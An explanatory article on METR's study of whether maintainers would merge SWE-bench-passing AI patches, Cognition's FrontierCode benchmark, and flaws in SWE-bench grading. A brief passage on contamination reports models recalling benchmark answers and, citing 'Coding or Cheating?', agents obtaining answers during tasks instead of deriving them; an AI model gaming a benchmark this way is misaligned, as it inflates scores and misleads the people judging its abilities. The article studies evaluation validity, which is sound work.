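# Code that passes SWE-bench but would not be merged: METR's finding and Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark

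## The claim and who measured it

Maintainers of open-source software projects would turn down over half of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard test of how well AI systems program. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, measured this and published the result on 10 March 2026. In June, Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent, launched a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) called FrontierCode. A news headline the same day wrongly attributed METR's finding to FrontierCode.

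The misattribution is understandable because METR and Cognition both asked whether a project's maintainers would accept AI-written code, and both came to think that scores on the usual tests are too high. But they used quite different methods, and only one of them produced the number.

### How a change gets into a project

Suppose a user of scikit-learn, a free Python library for machine learning, finds that a function returns a wrong result. The user reports this as an issue, an entry on the project's public list of problems and requests. Someone then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code that fixes the fault. To offer the patch to scikit-learn, its author opens a pull request (PR), which puts the changes on a web page where others can comment on them line by line.

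Maintainers have the authority to accept or refuse changes to the project. If a maintainer is satisfied with a pull request, they merge it, which writes the changes into the project's main code, usually called "main". Otherwise, they can close it, or ask for changes and look again later. Maintainers have reason to care about more than whether the code works today, because they will have to fix, explain and build on it for years, and the patch's author may never come back.

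AI systems now write patches too. A language model on its own only takes in text and puts out text, so to work on a codebase it needs a harness, which is software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also lists mini-SWE-agent and Cognition's Devin. A model and its harness together make up a coding agent. Results tables often name only the model, though the same model can do better or worse depending on the tools its harness provides.

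SWE-bench is a collection of issues from real open-source projects that human contributors had already fixed. The agent gets an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, a program then applies the patch and runs tests on it; no maintainer reads the code.

SWE-bench has more than one set of tasks, and METR's number applies only to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published this set of 500 issues from 12 projects in August 2024, after people had checked the tasks for faulty tests. AI companies quoted their Verified scores for well over a year. On 23 February 2026, about two weeks before METR's result came out, OpenAI gave up the benchmark in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

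### METR's finding in March

METR's study is titled *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. The Decoder, a technology news site, names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches that AI agents had written for the benchmark, much as they would review any other pull request. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's automated grader.

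The March study was METR's second attempt at the question. In an earlier post, its staff had compared test results with their own code review on 18 tasks with one model. METR's staff do not run the projects, so their idea of acceptable code may differ from the maintainers'. The March study had maintainers review the patches, widened the sample to 95 tasks and five models, and did not tell the reviewers whether a human or an AI had written each patch. METR warns against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the patches in the earlier post were far larger.

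"Would not be merged" here means that a maintainer would not accept the patch as it stood. The decisions were hypothetical, since METR put the patches in a private copy of each project rather than submitting them to the real one. Reviewers could only accept a patch or request changes, so a patch sent back for changes might have been hopeless or might have been one round of comments away from acceptance. The finding leaves open whether the agent could have repaired a patch if told what was wrong, and METR says explicitly that it is not claiming a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

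According to METR's summary, the agents date from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. The newest model in the sample was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and METR notes that more recent models might give different results.

News sites covered the study within the month, but they did not all report the same figure. The Decoder reported that maintainers would never merge about half of the passing patches. LeadDev, a trade publication for engineering managers, put the rejected share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model. Both figures come from the same reviews. METR used "roughly half" in its summary, which allows for the fact that its reviewers also rejected some human-written patches that the projects had merged. Without that allowance the share is "over half", which is accurate but less cautious.

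### FrontierCode and the headline in June

Cognition announced its FrontierCode benchmark on 8 June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) first asks whether the maintainer would actually merge a PR. It argues that older benchmarks check only whether code works, not whether it is any good, and cites METR for the finding that models with high scores "often produce patches that wouldn't be accepted by human maintainers".

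Lu and colleagues credit the right people in that sentence, but they give no number, so a reader who saw the figure of one half in connection with FrontierCode got it elsewhere. Their claim is also slightly broader than the evidence. They refer to "these benchmarks" just after naming SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but METR had studied only Verified. Something similar may well be true of Pro, though METR's experiment can't show it.

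Cognition built a new benchmark, FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, with detailed criteria for what they would accept, and Cognition then ran current models on those tasks. The launch results cover 150 new tasks, and the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores don't support conclusions about SWE-bench, because the models were solving different problems. To produce METR's figure, Cognition would have had to collect patches that had passed SWE-bench and ask maintainers whether they would merge them, and it did not report doing so.

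The judging also differed. METR's maintainers read the AI-written patches one by one. For FrontierCode, maintainers wrote down their standards in advance, and software (in part another language model) applies them to whatever the agent submits. FrontierCode can therefore test new models without calling the maintainers back, which METR's method does not allow. However, a FrontierCode result is a prediction of what a maintainer would decide, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the written criteria.

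Lu and colleagues call FrontierCode the first benchmark to measure mergeability, meaning whether code is good enough for a maintainer to accept. METR had reported on mergeability three months earlier, but the claim is probably still correct, because METR ran a one-off study and didn't offer a benchmark for others to use.

One result in the launch post does compare FrontierCode with a SWE-bench test, which may have added to the confusion. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-bench Pro, using "false positive" to mean a wrong solution that the grader accepts. METR's count was broader. It included every patch that passed the tests but that a maintainer would still send back, even if the patch fixed the bug and the code was only untidy. The 81% figure compares the error rates of two graders and does not measure the share of passing patches a maintainer would refuse.

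The newsletter Latent Space (2026), whose writers describe themselves as "personally involved" in FrontierCode, distinguished METR's finding from the FrontierCode work. Its coverage, published the day FrontierCode launched, introduced METR's finding with the word "Separately" and gave the title of METR's study. But the same sentence then says that the FrontierCode report measured and addressed the problem of false positives, so someone skimming it could mistake the two findings for one.

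Swyx, a writer and engineer whom Lu and colleagues thank as an outside contributor, presented the benchmark in a Hacker News thread started by the user streamer45. He listed what he considered the headlines: about 3,000 grading criteria, the hours of work by maintainers, the 81% figure, and the 13% score on the hardest tasks. He did not list a finding that maintainers would refuse half of all passing SWE-bench patches, presumably because it wasn't the team's own. It would have made a better headline than any of those he listed.

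On the day of the launch, the news aggregator Digg ran a headline that wrongly attributed the "over half" finding to FrontierCode. Digg later changed the headline. The misattribution has no bearing on whether the figure is right.

Still, attributing METR's "over half" figure to FrontierCode makes it look newer than it is. Cognition was testing Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by June 2026, so readers would naturally assume that the figure describes models like those, but METR's sample stopped at models from 2025. Applying the figure to later models would require a fresh set of reviews, which FrontierCode's launch did not supply.

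### A nonprofit and a vendor

The attribution also matters because the two organisations have different things at stake. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR says that for most of its history this has meant measuring what agents can do on a computer, from suggesting small code edits to carrying out AI research unaided. It publishes its research and works with AI developers on evaluations and incident investigations.

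An organisation with that purpose has good reason to check what benchmark scores mean, because forecasts that rely on them will go wrong if a score of 60% does not mean that an agent can handle 60% of real issues. METR also had an earlier result to explain. In early 2025 it found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, even though the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Patches that pass the tests but need more work before they can be merged would explain some of that slowdown, and METR tentatively suggests that its later result makes it "slightly less surprising".

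Cognition is a large company whose main product is Devin, which it launched in 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". In *More Devins in More Places* (2026), published on 27 May, less than two weeks before FrontierCode appeared, Cognition said it had raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $26 billion and its revenue was running at $492 million a year. It lists Citi, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army among its customers. Cognition calls itself an "agent lab", meaning it builds agents on top of models from all the major developers.

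Cognition also trains its own models, so it competes with some of the companies whose models it ranks. At the time of the launch, its model was SWE-1.6. In September it released SWE-2, which it had trained further from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cognition also uses FrontierCode to market its models. The second sentence of its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the new model scored 50.0% on the benchmark, within a point of a leading Anthropic model, at a much lower cost.

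That is a reason to examine FrontierCode's results closely, but not to assume that Cognition has skewed them. One commenter on Hacker News took SWE-1.6's poor score as a sign that the benchmark was honest. Better evidence came in October, when Cognition released a harder version with new tasks. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), SWE-2 drops from 50.0% on the previous version to 23.9%, and from third place to sixth of the eight models compared. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, loses only about nine points.

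## What a SWE-bench pass shows and what it leaves unchecked

A patch passes SWE-bench if the patched code passes a fixed set of tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and checks the result. For example, a test for a function that adds up a shopping basket might use items priced at £3 and £4 and check that the function returns £7. That test would not detect a bug that occurs only when the basket is empty.

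### From an issue to a verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. The researchers kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Each contains a fix, known as the golden patch, and the tests that came with it. The researchers ran those tests without the fix and then with it, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

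An agent attempting a task sees the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. When it finishes, the automated grader applies its patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the patch solves the reported problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, and are meant to catch a patch that breaks something else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

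A patch has to pass every test in both groups. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a fix that breaks another feature and a failure to produce any patch therefore all count as unsolved. The headline score is the percentage of tasks solved, so a patch gets no extra credit for being simpler or easier to maintain than the one the project merged.

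The grader also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, as Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noticed in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* It skips the project's other test files, even where one of them would have exposed a fault. Whoever wrote the tests in the pull request was checking one particular fix and had no reason to plan for all the other ways in which someone might get it wrong.

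### A patch that passes with two faults

Take an invented project that keeps a shop's accounts. Its `read_order` function crashes on a price such as "1,200", because Python can't turn text with a comma in it into a number. A user reports the crash. The project already has a helper function, `clean_number`, which removes commas, but `read_order` doesn't use it. The `read_refund` function has the same bug, though the user hasn't run into it. An agent submits this patch:

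```python
def remove_commas(text):
    return text.replace(",", "")

def read_order(row):
    return float(remove_commas(row["price"]))
```

Suppose the person who originally fixed the issue used `clean_number` in both functions but wrote only one new test, which reads an order priced at "1,200". The agent's patch passes that test. It also passes the older tests, which read orders and refunds without commas, so the grader marks the task as solved.

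The next refund of 1,200 will still crash the program. One more test, for a refund with a comma in the price, would have caught this.

The duplicate helper is a different kind of fault. No test of the program's behaviour can detect it, because `remove_commas` and `clean_number` give the same output for every input. But the copy makes later changes easier to get wrong. If the shop starts taking prices from Germany, where a comma marks the decimals, someone has to notice that both functions need changing.

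Better tests can close only one of these two gaps, the one that let the refund bug pass. Nearly all the research on SWE-bench's weaknesses is about that gap. The two are easy to confuse because either can allow a patch to pass that a maintainer might refuse.

### How often wrong patches pass

The refund bug makes the shop patch a false positive. A false negative is the opposite, a valid patch that the grader rejects. Estimates of the share of false positives vary a good deal. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual review of 251 patches written by an agent running GPT-4. Of those patches, 12.75% were wrong but had passed.

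Wang and colleagues studied passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. When they ran all of each project's tests instead of a few files, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed. To find faults that no existing test covered, they had a language model write new tests that would give different results on the agent's patch and the golden patch. They obtained such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

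A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what the program should do where the patches differed. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which had raised the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points. They counted none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the real share may well be higher.

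One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Under a certain setting, SymPy crashed when creating a point with ordinary coordinates and gave an error about imaginary ones. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates under that setting. This stopped the crash, but SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to write extra tests, and found 36 SWE-bench tasks whose own tests were insufficient, 26 of them in Verified. In the paper's opening example, the patch had to make a function in the charting library seaborn handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test used data with gaps in both inputs, so a patch could pass even if it raised an error when only one had gaps. The paper also found that the grader sometimes parsed its test logs incorrectly, for example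 by treating a line of description as a test name. Correcting the parsing exposed 79 wrong patches that had been counted as passes in Verified.

The highest estimate so far comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), whose new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard. GPT-5 wrote some of these tests to cover lines of code that the existing tests never reached. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the golden patch that still passed, along with tests to catch them. Under the new tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, like the forgotten refund.

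Tests this aggressive can also be unfair. The team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the golden patch, and corrected them before reporting the result. Even so, some of the remaining rejections look debatable. In the paper's main example, from the web framework Django, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used a text password, but the new one used a number. The issue, at least as the paper summarises it, was only about passing the password in a different way. A maintainer might not reject a patch over this.

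There is probably no single false positive rate, because the figure depends on which agents the researchers studied and how hard they looked for faults.

### Valid patches that fail, and the end of Verified

The people who screened SWE-bench Verified were mostly worried about false negatives. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers on each. They looked for issues too vague to act on and for tests that would reject valid solutions. One scikit-learn test, for instance, required a warning with exact wording that appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in Verified from the rest.

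GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Easier tasks may explain part of the rise, but scores also increased among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

The developers could mention in a free-text comment that a test was too lenient, but neither of the two main questions covered this. "Verified" therefore means that people checked whether the tasks were fair to the agent, not whether a passing patch was correct.

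The screening missed many of the faults it was meant to catch. By February 2026, the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details specific to how the original fix was written. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description.

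In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which was added by the golden patch and isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before any tests run.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 hard tasks that OpenAI audited. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Still, an agent that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, so once scores reached 80.9%, there was very little improvement left to measure.

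OpenAI's other reason for dropping Verified was contamination, where a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. This is hard to avoid because the fixes have been public for years. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter as dating from around Django 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce golden patches or exact task details, in Gemini's case from only a task's ID number.

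That showed contamination in some tasks, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimates how common it is. Human experts revealed each Verified issue a little at a time to a model that had no access to the code, and checked whether its answers contained details it hadn't yet been given. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall the patch or the tests for more than 18%.

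Contamination worsens the problem of overly strict tests. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes, while one that works out a good fix from the issue fails. Agents can also find an answer while they work. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that on hard problems the leading models often obtain the answer instead of deriving it.

### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for Verified, uses the same two groups of tests on different tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 731 public tasks from 11 projects in four languages (Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript) and another 1,134 that are private. The average golden patch changes 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench. At launch, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public tasks.

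The team at the data company Scale AI tried to address both of Verified's known problems. To limit contamination, it took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. The team hoped AI companies would keep such code out of their training data. To limit false negatives, people rewrote the issues, added a list of requirements, and named any functions the tests expected.

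Changing the harness can move a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro by more than ten points. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% of the tasks with a bare command line and 50.7% in Codex.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, based partly on Claude's analysis. The audit found that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let users of the forum software NodeBB register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another, the project's "is not one of" operator originally did the same as "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before anyone corrected it, so an agent that got the operator right would fail.

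By July 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks had reached 80.3%, and OpenAI had done its own audit. The resulting report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its rankings.

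In October, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. The most common fault, found in 247 tasks, was a grading set-up in which the result could depend on something other than the patch. In another 141, the tests required something the instructions didn't state. When engineers rewrote an instruction in response to a complaint, a second engineer who had never seen the task had to solve it from the new text alone.

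On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). Some failures on the old version were caused by flaws in the benchmark. One task required the program to drop ".app" from the end of a name, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. No agent passed until it was added, and then all five did.

The repairs did less about lenient tests. The engineers found 34 tasks in which these were the main fault, added a check to one, and discarded the other 33, since writing new tests was not part of their job. Other lenient tests may remain. When Yu and colleagues applied their SWE-ABS method to 150 tasks from the original Pro, agents' scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified, so a harder benchmark does not necessarily have stricter tests.

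### What no extra test would show

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. A benchmark that fully met this demanding standard would still accept the shop patch with its duplicate helper, once the agent had fixed the refund bug, because the instructions don't mention helpers. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their original paper and list code quality, readability and ease of maintenance under future work.

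Automated tests can check some matters of style. Wang and colleagues found project tests that look for stray spaces at the ends of lines, for example. They excluded patches that failed only on such points because they wanted to know whether the code worked, so their 11% omits untidy code by design. The SWE-ABS figure of 19.78% doesn't measure duplication in working code either. Neither figure estimates the share of passing patches that a maintainer would reject, which METR put at roughly half.

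Other patches aren't well described as either wrong or badly written. Wang and colleagues couldn't classify 51 patches, including one for Matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving a figure crashed because one of its components couldn't be saved. The agent's patch left that component blank when the figure was loaded again, while the golden patch kept it available. The issue didn't specify which behavior was right. The researchers couldn't tell from the code, the tests and the golden patch, so they would have had to ask someone who runs the project.

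## METR's experiment with project maintainers

METR recruited the four maintainers by cold email. Two were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx (which builds documentation), and one was from pytest (which runs tests for Python programs). METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

The earlier trial, in which METR's own staff reviewed the patches, had a bleaker result. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. The staff read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and found none fit to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four that passed, about a third of the time the original maintainers had spent on a typical task. However, four patches are too few to establish a rejection rate.

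### What the maintainers reviewed

The March 2026 study covers the 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified that come from the three projects. The software developer Simon Willison lists 44 from Sphinx, 32 from scikit-learn and 19 from pytest. Django and SymPy, which together supply 306 of the benchmark's 500 issues, had no maintainer in the study. METR checked that each model's test score on the 95 issues was close to its score on all 500, so the issues are probably of typical difficulty. Django's maintainers could still be stricter or more lenient than pytest's.

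METR used existing patches from Epoch AI, which had run five models on the benchmark: the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Four of the five are Anthropic models because Anthropic had led the benchmark for most of its history. METR dropped the roughly 2% of patches that were corrupted. It also deleted any debugging files the agents had left behind, since the agents hadn't been told to remove them.

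METR then put each patch into a private copy of the project on GitHub, where the real reviews take place, with the code restored to its state when the issue was open. The maintainers reviewed the patches in waves, with no more than one patch per issue in each wave. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they would in real life, with two exceptions. The first concerned continuous integration, a system that projects normally use to automatically run the tests and check the formatting of every new pull request. It wouldn't work on the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had already passed an automated grader. The second exception was that METR asked them to ignore missing tests. A project would usually expect a fix to come with a test, but the agents had not been asked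 to write any. All four passing patches in the 2025 trial had lacked adequate tests, so this exception may have prevented many rejections.

Besides their decision, the maintainers gave a reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

Of the 296 AI patches mentioned in the news reports, 265 had passed the tests, based on METR's counts for the five models. The other 31 appear to be failing patches that maintainers read as a side check. In the main results, METR counted every failing patch as rejected without showing it to anyone.

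### Why METR adjusted the figures

Maintainers can be inconsistent, and a strict one might reject almost any patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 golden patches, the ones the projects had originally merged, for a random half of the issues. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%).

Most of the other 15 were not bad patches. On average, the maintainers judged the golden patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. METR concludes that whether a nearly finished patch is accepted depends partly on the reviewer's taste. It therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were merged as often as the golden ones would score 100%.

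In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 issues, 60 of its patches pass the tests, and the maintainers accept 24 of those 60.

- Before the adjustment, they have merged 24 out of 60 passing patches, which is 40%. They have rejected 60%.
- After it, the merge rate of 24% becomes 24 ÷ 0.68, or about 35%. That is 59% of the 60% that passed, so the rejected share falls to 41%.

The same reviews therefore support "over half" without the adjustment and something a little under half with it.

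METR's real averages are close to the invented ones. The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, a test score of about 56%. The maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points lower than the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points lower after it. Dividing each gap by 56 gives the share of passing patches that the maintainers rejected, about 62% before the adjustment and 43% after. METR's "roughly half" is the 43% rounded up. The half to two-thirds that LeadDev reported is the unadjusted share, which varied between models.

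The unadjusted figure measures how often these four maintainers rejected a patch. The adjusted figure estimates how often they would have done so if they had accepted every patch that deserved it. The adjustment treats all 15 rejections of golden patches as noise, although standards may have risen since the projects merged them. It also assumes that reviewers are as likely to be unfairly strict with an AI's patch as with a person's, and that they never accept a bad patch by mistake.

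The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, so chance could easily have moved it by 13 points in either direction. In the invented example, a baseline of 55% would lower the adjusted rejection rate to 27%, and a baseline of 81% would raise it to 51%. METR says its published error ranges don't account for this uncertainty. There is clearly a gap, but "roughly half" is a less precise estimate than the error bars suggest.

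### The size of the gap

The adjusted gap of 24.2 points has a standard error of 2.7, a measure of how much the result might vary by chance. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, here between 19 and 30 points. The unadjusted gap of 34.9 points has a standard error of 2.2. Chance is very unlikely to explain all of either gap.

METR estimated these errors by repeatedly drawing random samples from its patches and recalculating the result each time. This accounts for chance differences in which patches it had, but not in which maintainers answered its emails. With four reviewers, differences in who answered could matter more.

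The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn (standard error 4.6), 23.3 for Sphinx (4.1) and 43.1 for pytest (5.2). The pytest result comes from one maintainer and 19 issues. The gap may be larger there because pytest has higher standards than the other projects or because this maintainer does, and the data don't show which. The average gap for the other two projects, weighted by number of issues, is about 21 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on pytest.

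Scikit-learn had two reviewers, and METR divided the patches between them at random. This was a sensible way to save time, but it means the study didn't directly measure how often two maintainers of the same project would agree about a patch.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. A model with a 50-minute time horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person 50 minutes, and a larger share of shorter ones. METR estimated each model's time horizon twice, first counting a passed test as success and then counting only a maintainer's acceptance.

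| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon is roughly seven times as long when based on the tests as when based on the maintainers' decisions. This seems a much larger difference than the 24-point gap, though both come from the same reviews. Part of the reason is that, judging by its description of the method, METR didn't apply the golden-baseline adjustment to the success rates behind these horizons. Success rates on SWE-bench also fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate greatly shortens the task length at which it reaches 50%.

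The individual numbers are also uncertain. SWE-bench gives task lengths only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to replace each range with a single value. Vals AI, a company that tests models, counts 455 tasks under an hour and only 45 above it. METR therefore had few distinct lengths and had to extrapolate beyond them. METR considers the large difference in level robust, but whether GPT-5's horizon is two minutes or five is much less certain.

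### Could the method have created the gap?

METR assumes that a maintainer would reject every patch that fails the tests. This is the assumption most open to challenge, because SWE-bench's tests also fail some valid patches. If maintainers would have merged some of the failing patches, METR's estimate of the merge rate is too low and its estimate of the gap is too high.

METR ran a side check to test this. Maintainers read 31 failing patches on 27 issues and found that the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). Correcting for this rate barely changed the results. In the invented example, the correction would add one to two patches to the 24 that the maintainers accepted and shrink the adjusted gap from about 25 points to 22.

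But 27 issues is a small sample, and METR took them from a pilot and a later check rather than choosing them at random. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, which would cut the gap in the example to about 13 points. Other estimates leave the rate uncertain. Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks in Verified at between 5% and 10%. OpenAI's audit found a far higher share, but only among hard tasks, so it can't give a rate for the whole benchmark, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out.

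Doubts about METR's assumption are a reason to discount the 24-point gap, but they don't affect the "over half" rejection rate. That rate counts only patches that passed the tests, so it would stay the same however many valid patches the grader had wrongly failed.

A maintainer reviewing a fifth attempt at the same issue might also be less patient than on the first, or might have worked out what a good fix looks like. METR compared decisions across the waves, adjusting for differences between models and issues. The chance of acceptance rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points with each wave, with a standard error of 3.7, so there is no sign of an effect in either direction.

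Finally, METR tried a more lenient measure, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Only about 15% of golden patches fell short of this standard. METR describes the outcome as very similar, with scores still roughly half the test scores, but the unadjusted gap narrowed from 34.9 points to 23.8. This suggests that about a third of the rejected patches were nearly good enough and that the rest needed more than minor fixes.

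### Whether the gap is growing

METR estimates that the maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. If that trend were real and continued, benchmark scores would become steadily more misleading. METR rightly calls the evidence weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR kept only the models that had led the field on release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The result also varied by project. The gap grew by more than 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest but shrank by 12 points a year for scikit-learn, with a standard error of 10.

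Even if the gap really did widen, that would not mean the passing patches were getting worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of the issues and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on about 66%. If maintainers had rejected 43% of the passing patches from both models, the gap would still have doubled, from 14 points to 28, because the newer model had more passing patches to reject. Over the 15 months between the two releases, that increase is slightly faster than the one METR measured. The measured trend is therefore what we would expect if the quality of passing patches had stayed the same or improved a little.

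Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much bolder conclusion from the same chart, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It ignores the test scores and compares three lines fitted to the five merge rates. The method leaves out each model in turn, fits each line to the other four and measures how badly it predicts the missing one. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a line with a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line.

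The flat line does only slightly better. Taking the square roots of these errors gives typical misses of about 10 percentage points for the flat line and 11 for the rising one. With five models, one unusual result could change which line does better. GPT-5 is an obvious candidate because it came out late in the period and METR found its code quality well below that of the Anthropic models. The sample also mixes Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models with one of its larger Opus models, so it doesn't consistently track each company's best model. The post is right that METR's data show no clear rise in merge rates during 2025, but the data are too limited to rule one out.

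### What the experiment leaves out

Each agent had one attempt at each issue and never saw the maintainer's comments, which is rarely how people work. The golden patches were the versions that projects finally merged, in many cases presumably after a reviewer had asked for changes. The gap between the 68% acceptance rate for golden patches and the roughly 38% rate for passing AI patches therefore doesn't show how much better people are at writing patches. To measure that, METR would also have needed the human authors' first drafts.

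METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. Its experiment used a single harness, in an older version that tended to produce lower scores than the AI companies published. METR guesses that a better harness would raise test scores and merge rates about equally, but a harness that told the agent to read the project's style guide might raise the merge rate far more than the test scores.

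The blinding was also imperfect. Maintainers might recognise a fix their project merged years ago, and METR notes that AI-written code often has recognisable traits. If reviewers guessed that a patch was AI-written and held it to a higher standard, the golden-baseline adjustment would not correct for that.

Outside criticism of the study has been mild. Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that rejections for code quality probably reflect the maintainers' subjectivity, because good style is a matter of opinion. METR's adjustment partly addresses this objection, since it allows for reviewers who are generally hard to please. Subjective rejections are also still relevant, because a patch has to satisfy the people who run the project, whether or not others share their taste.

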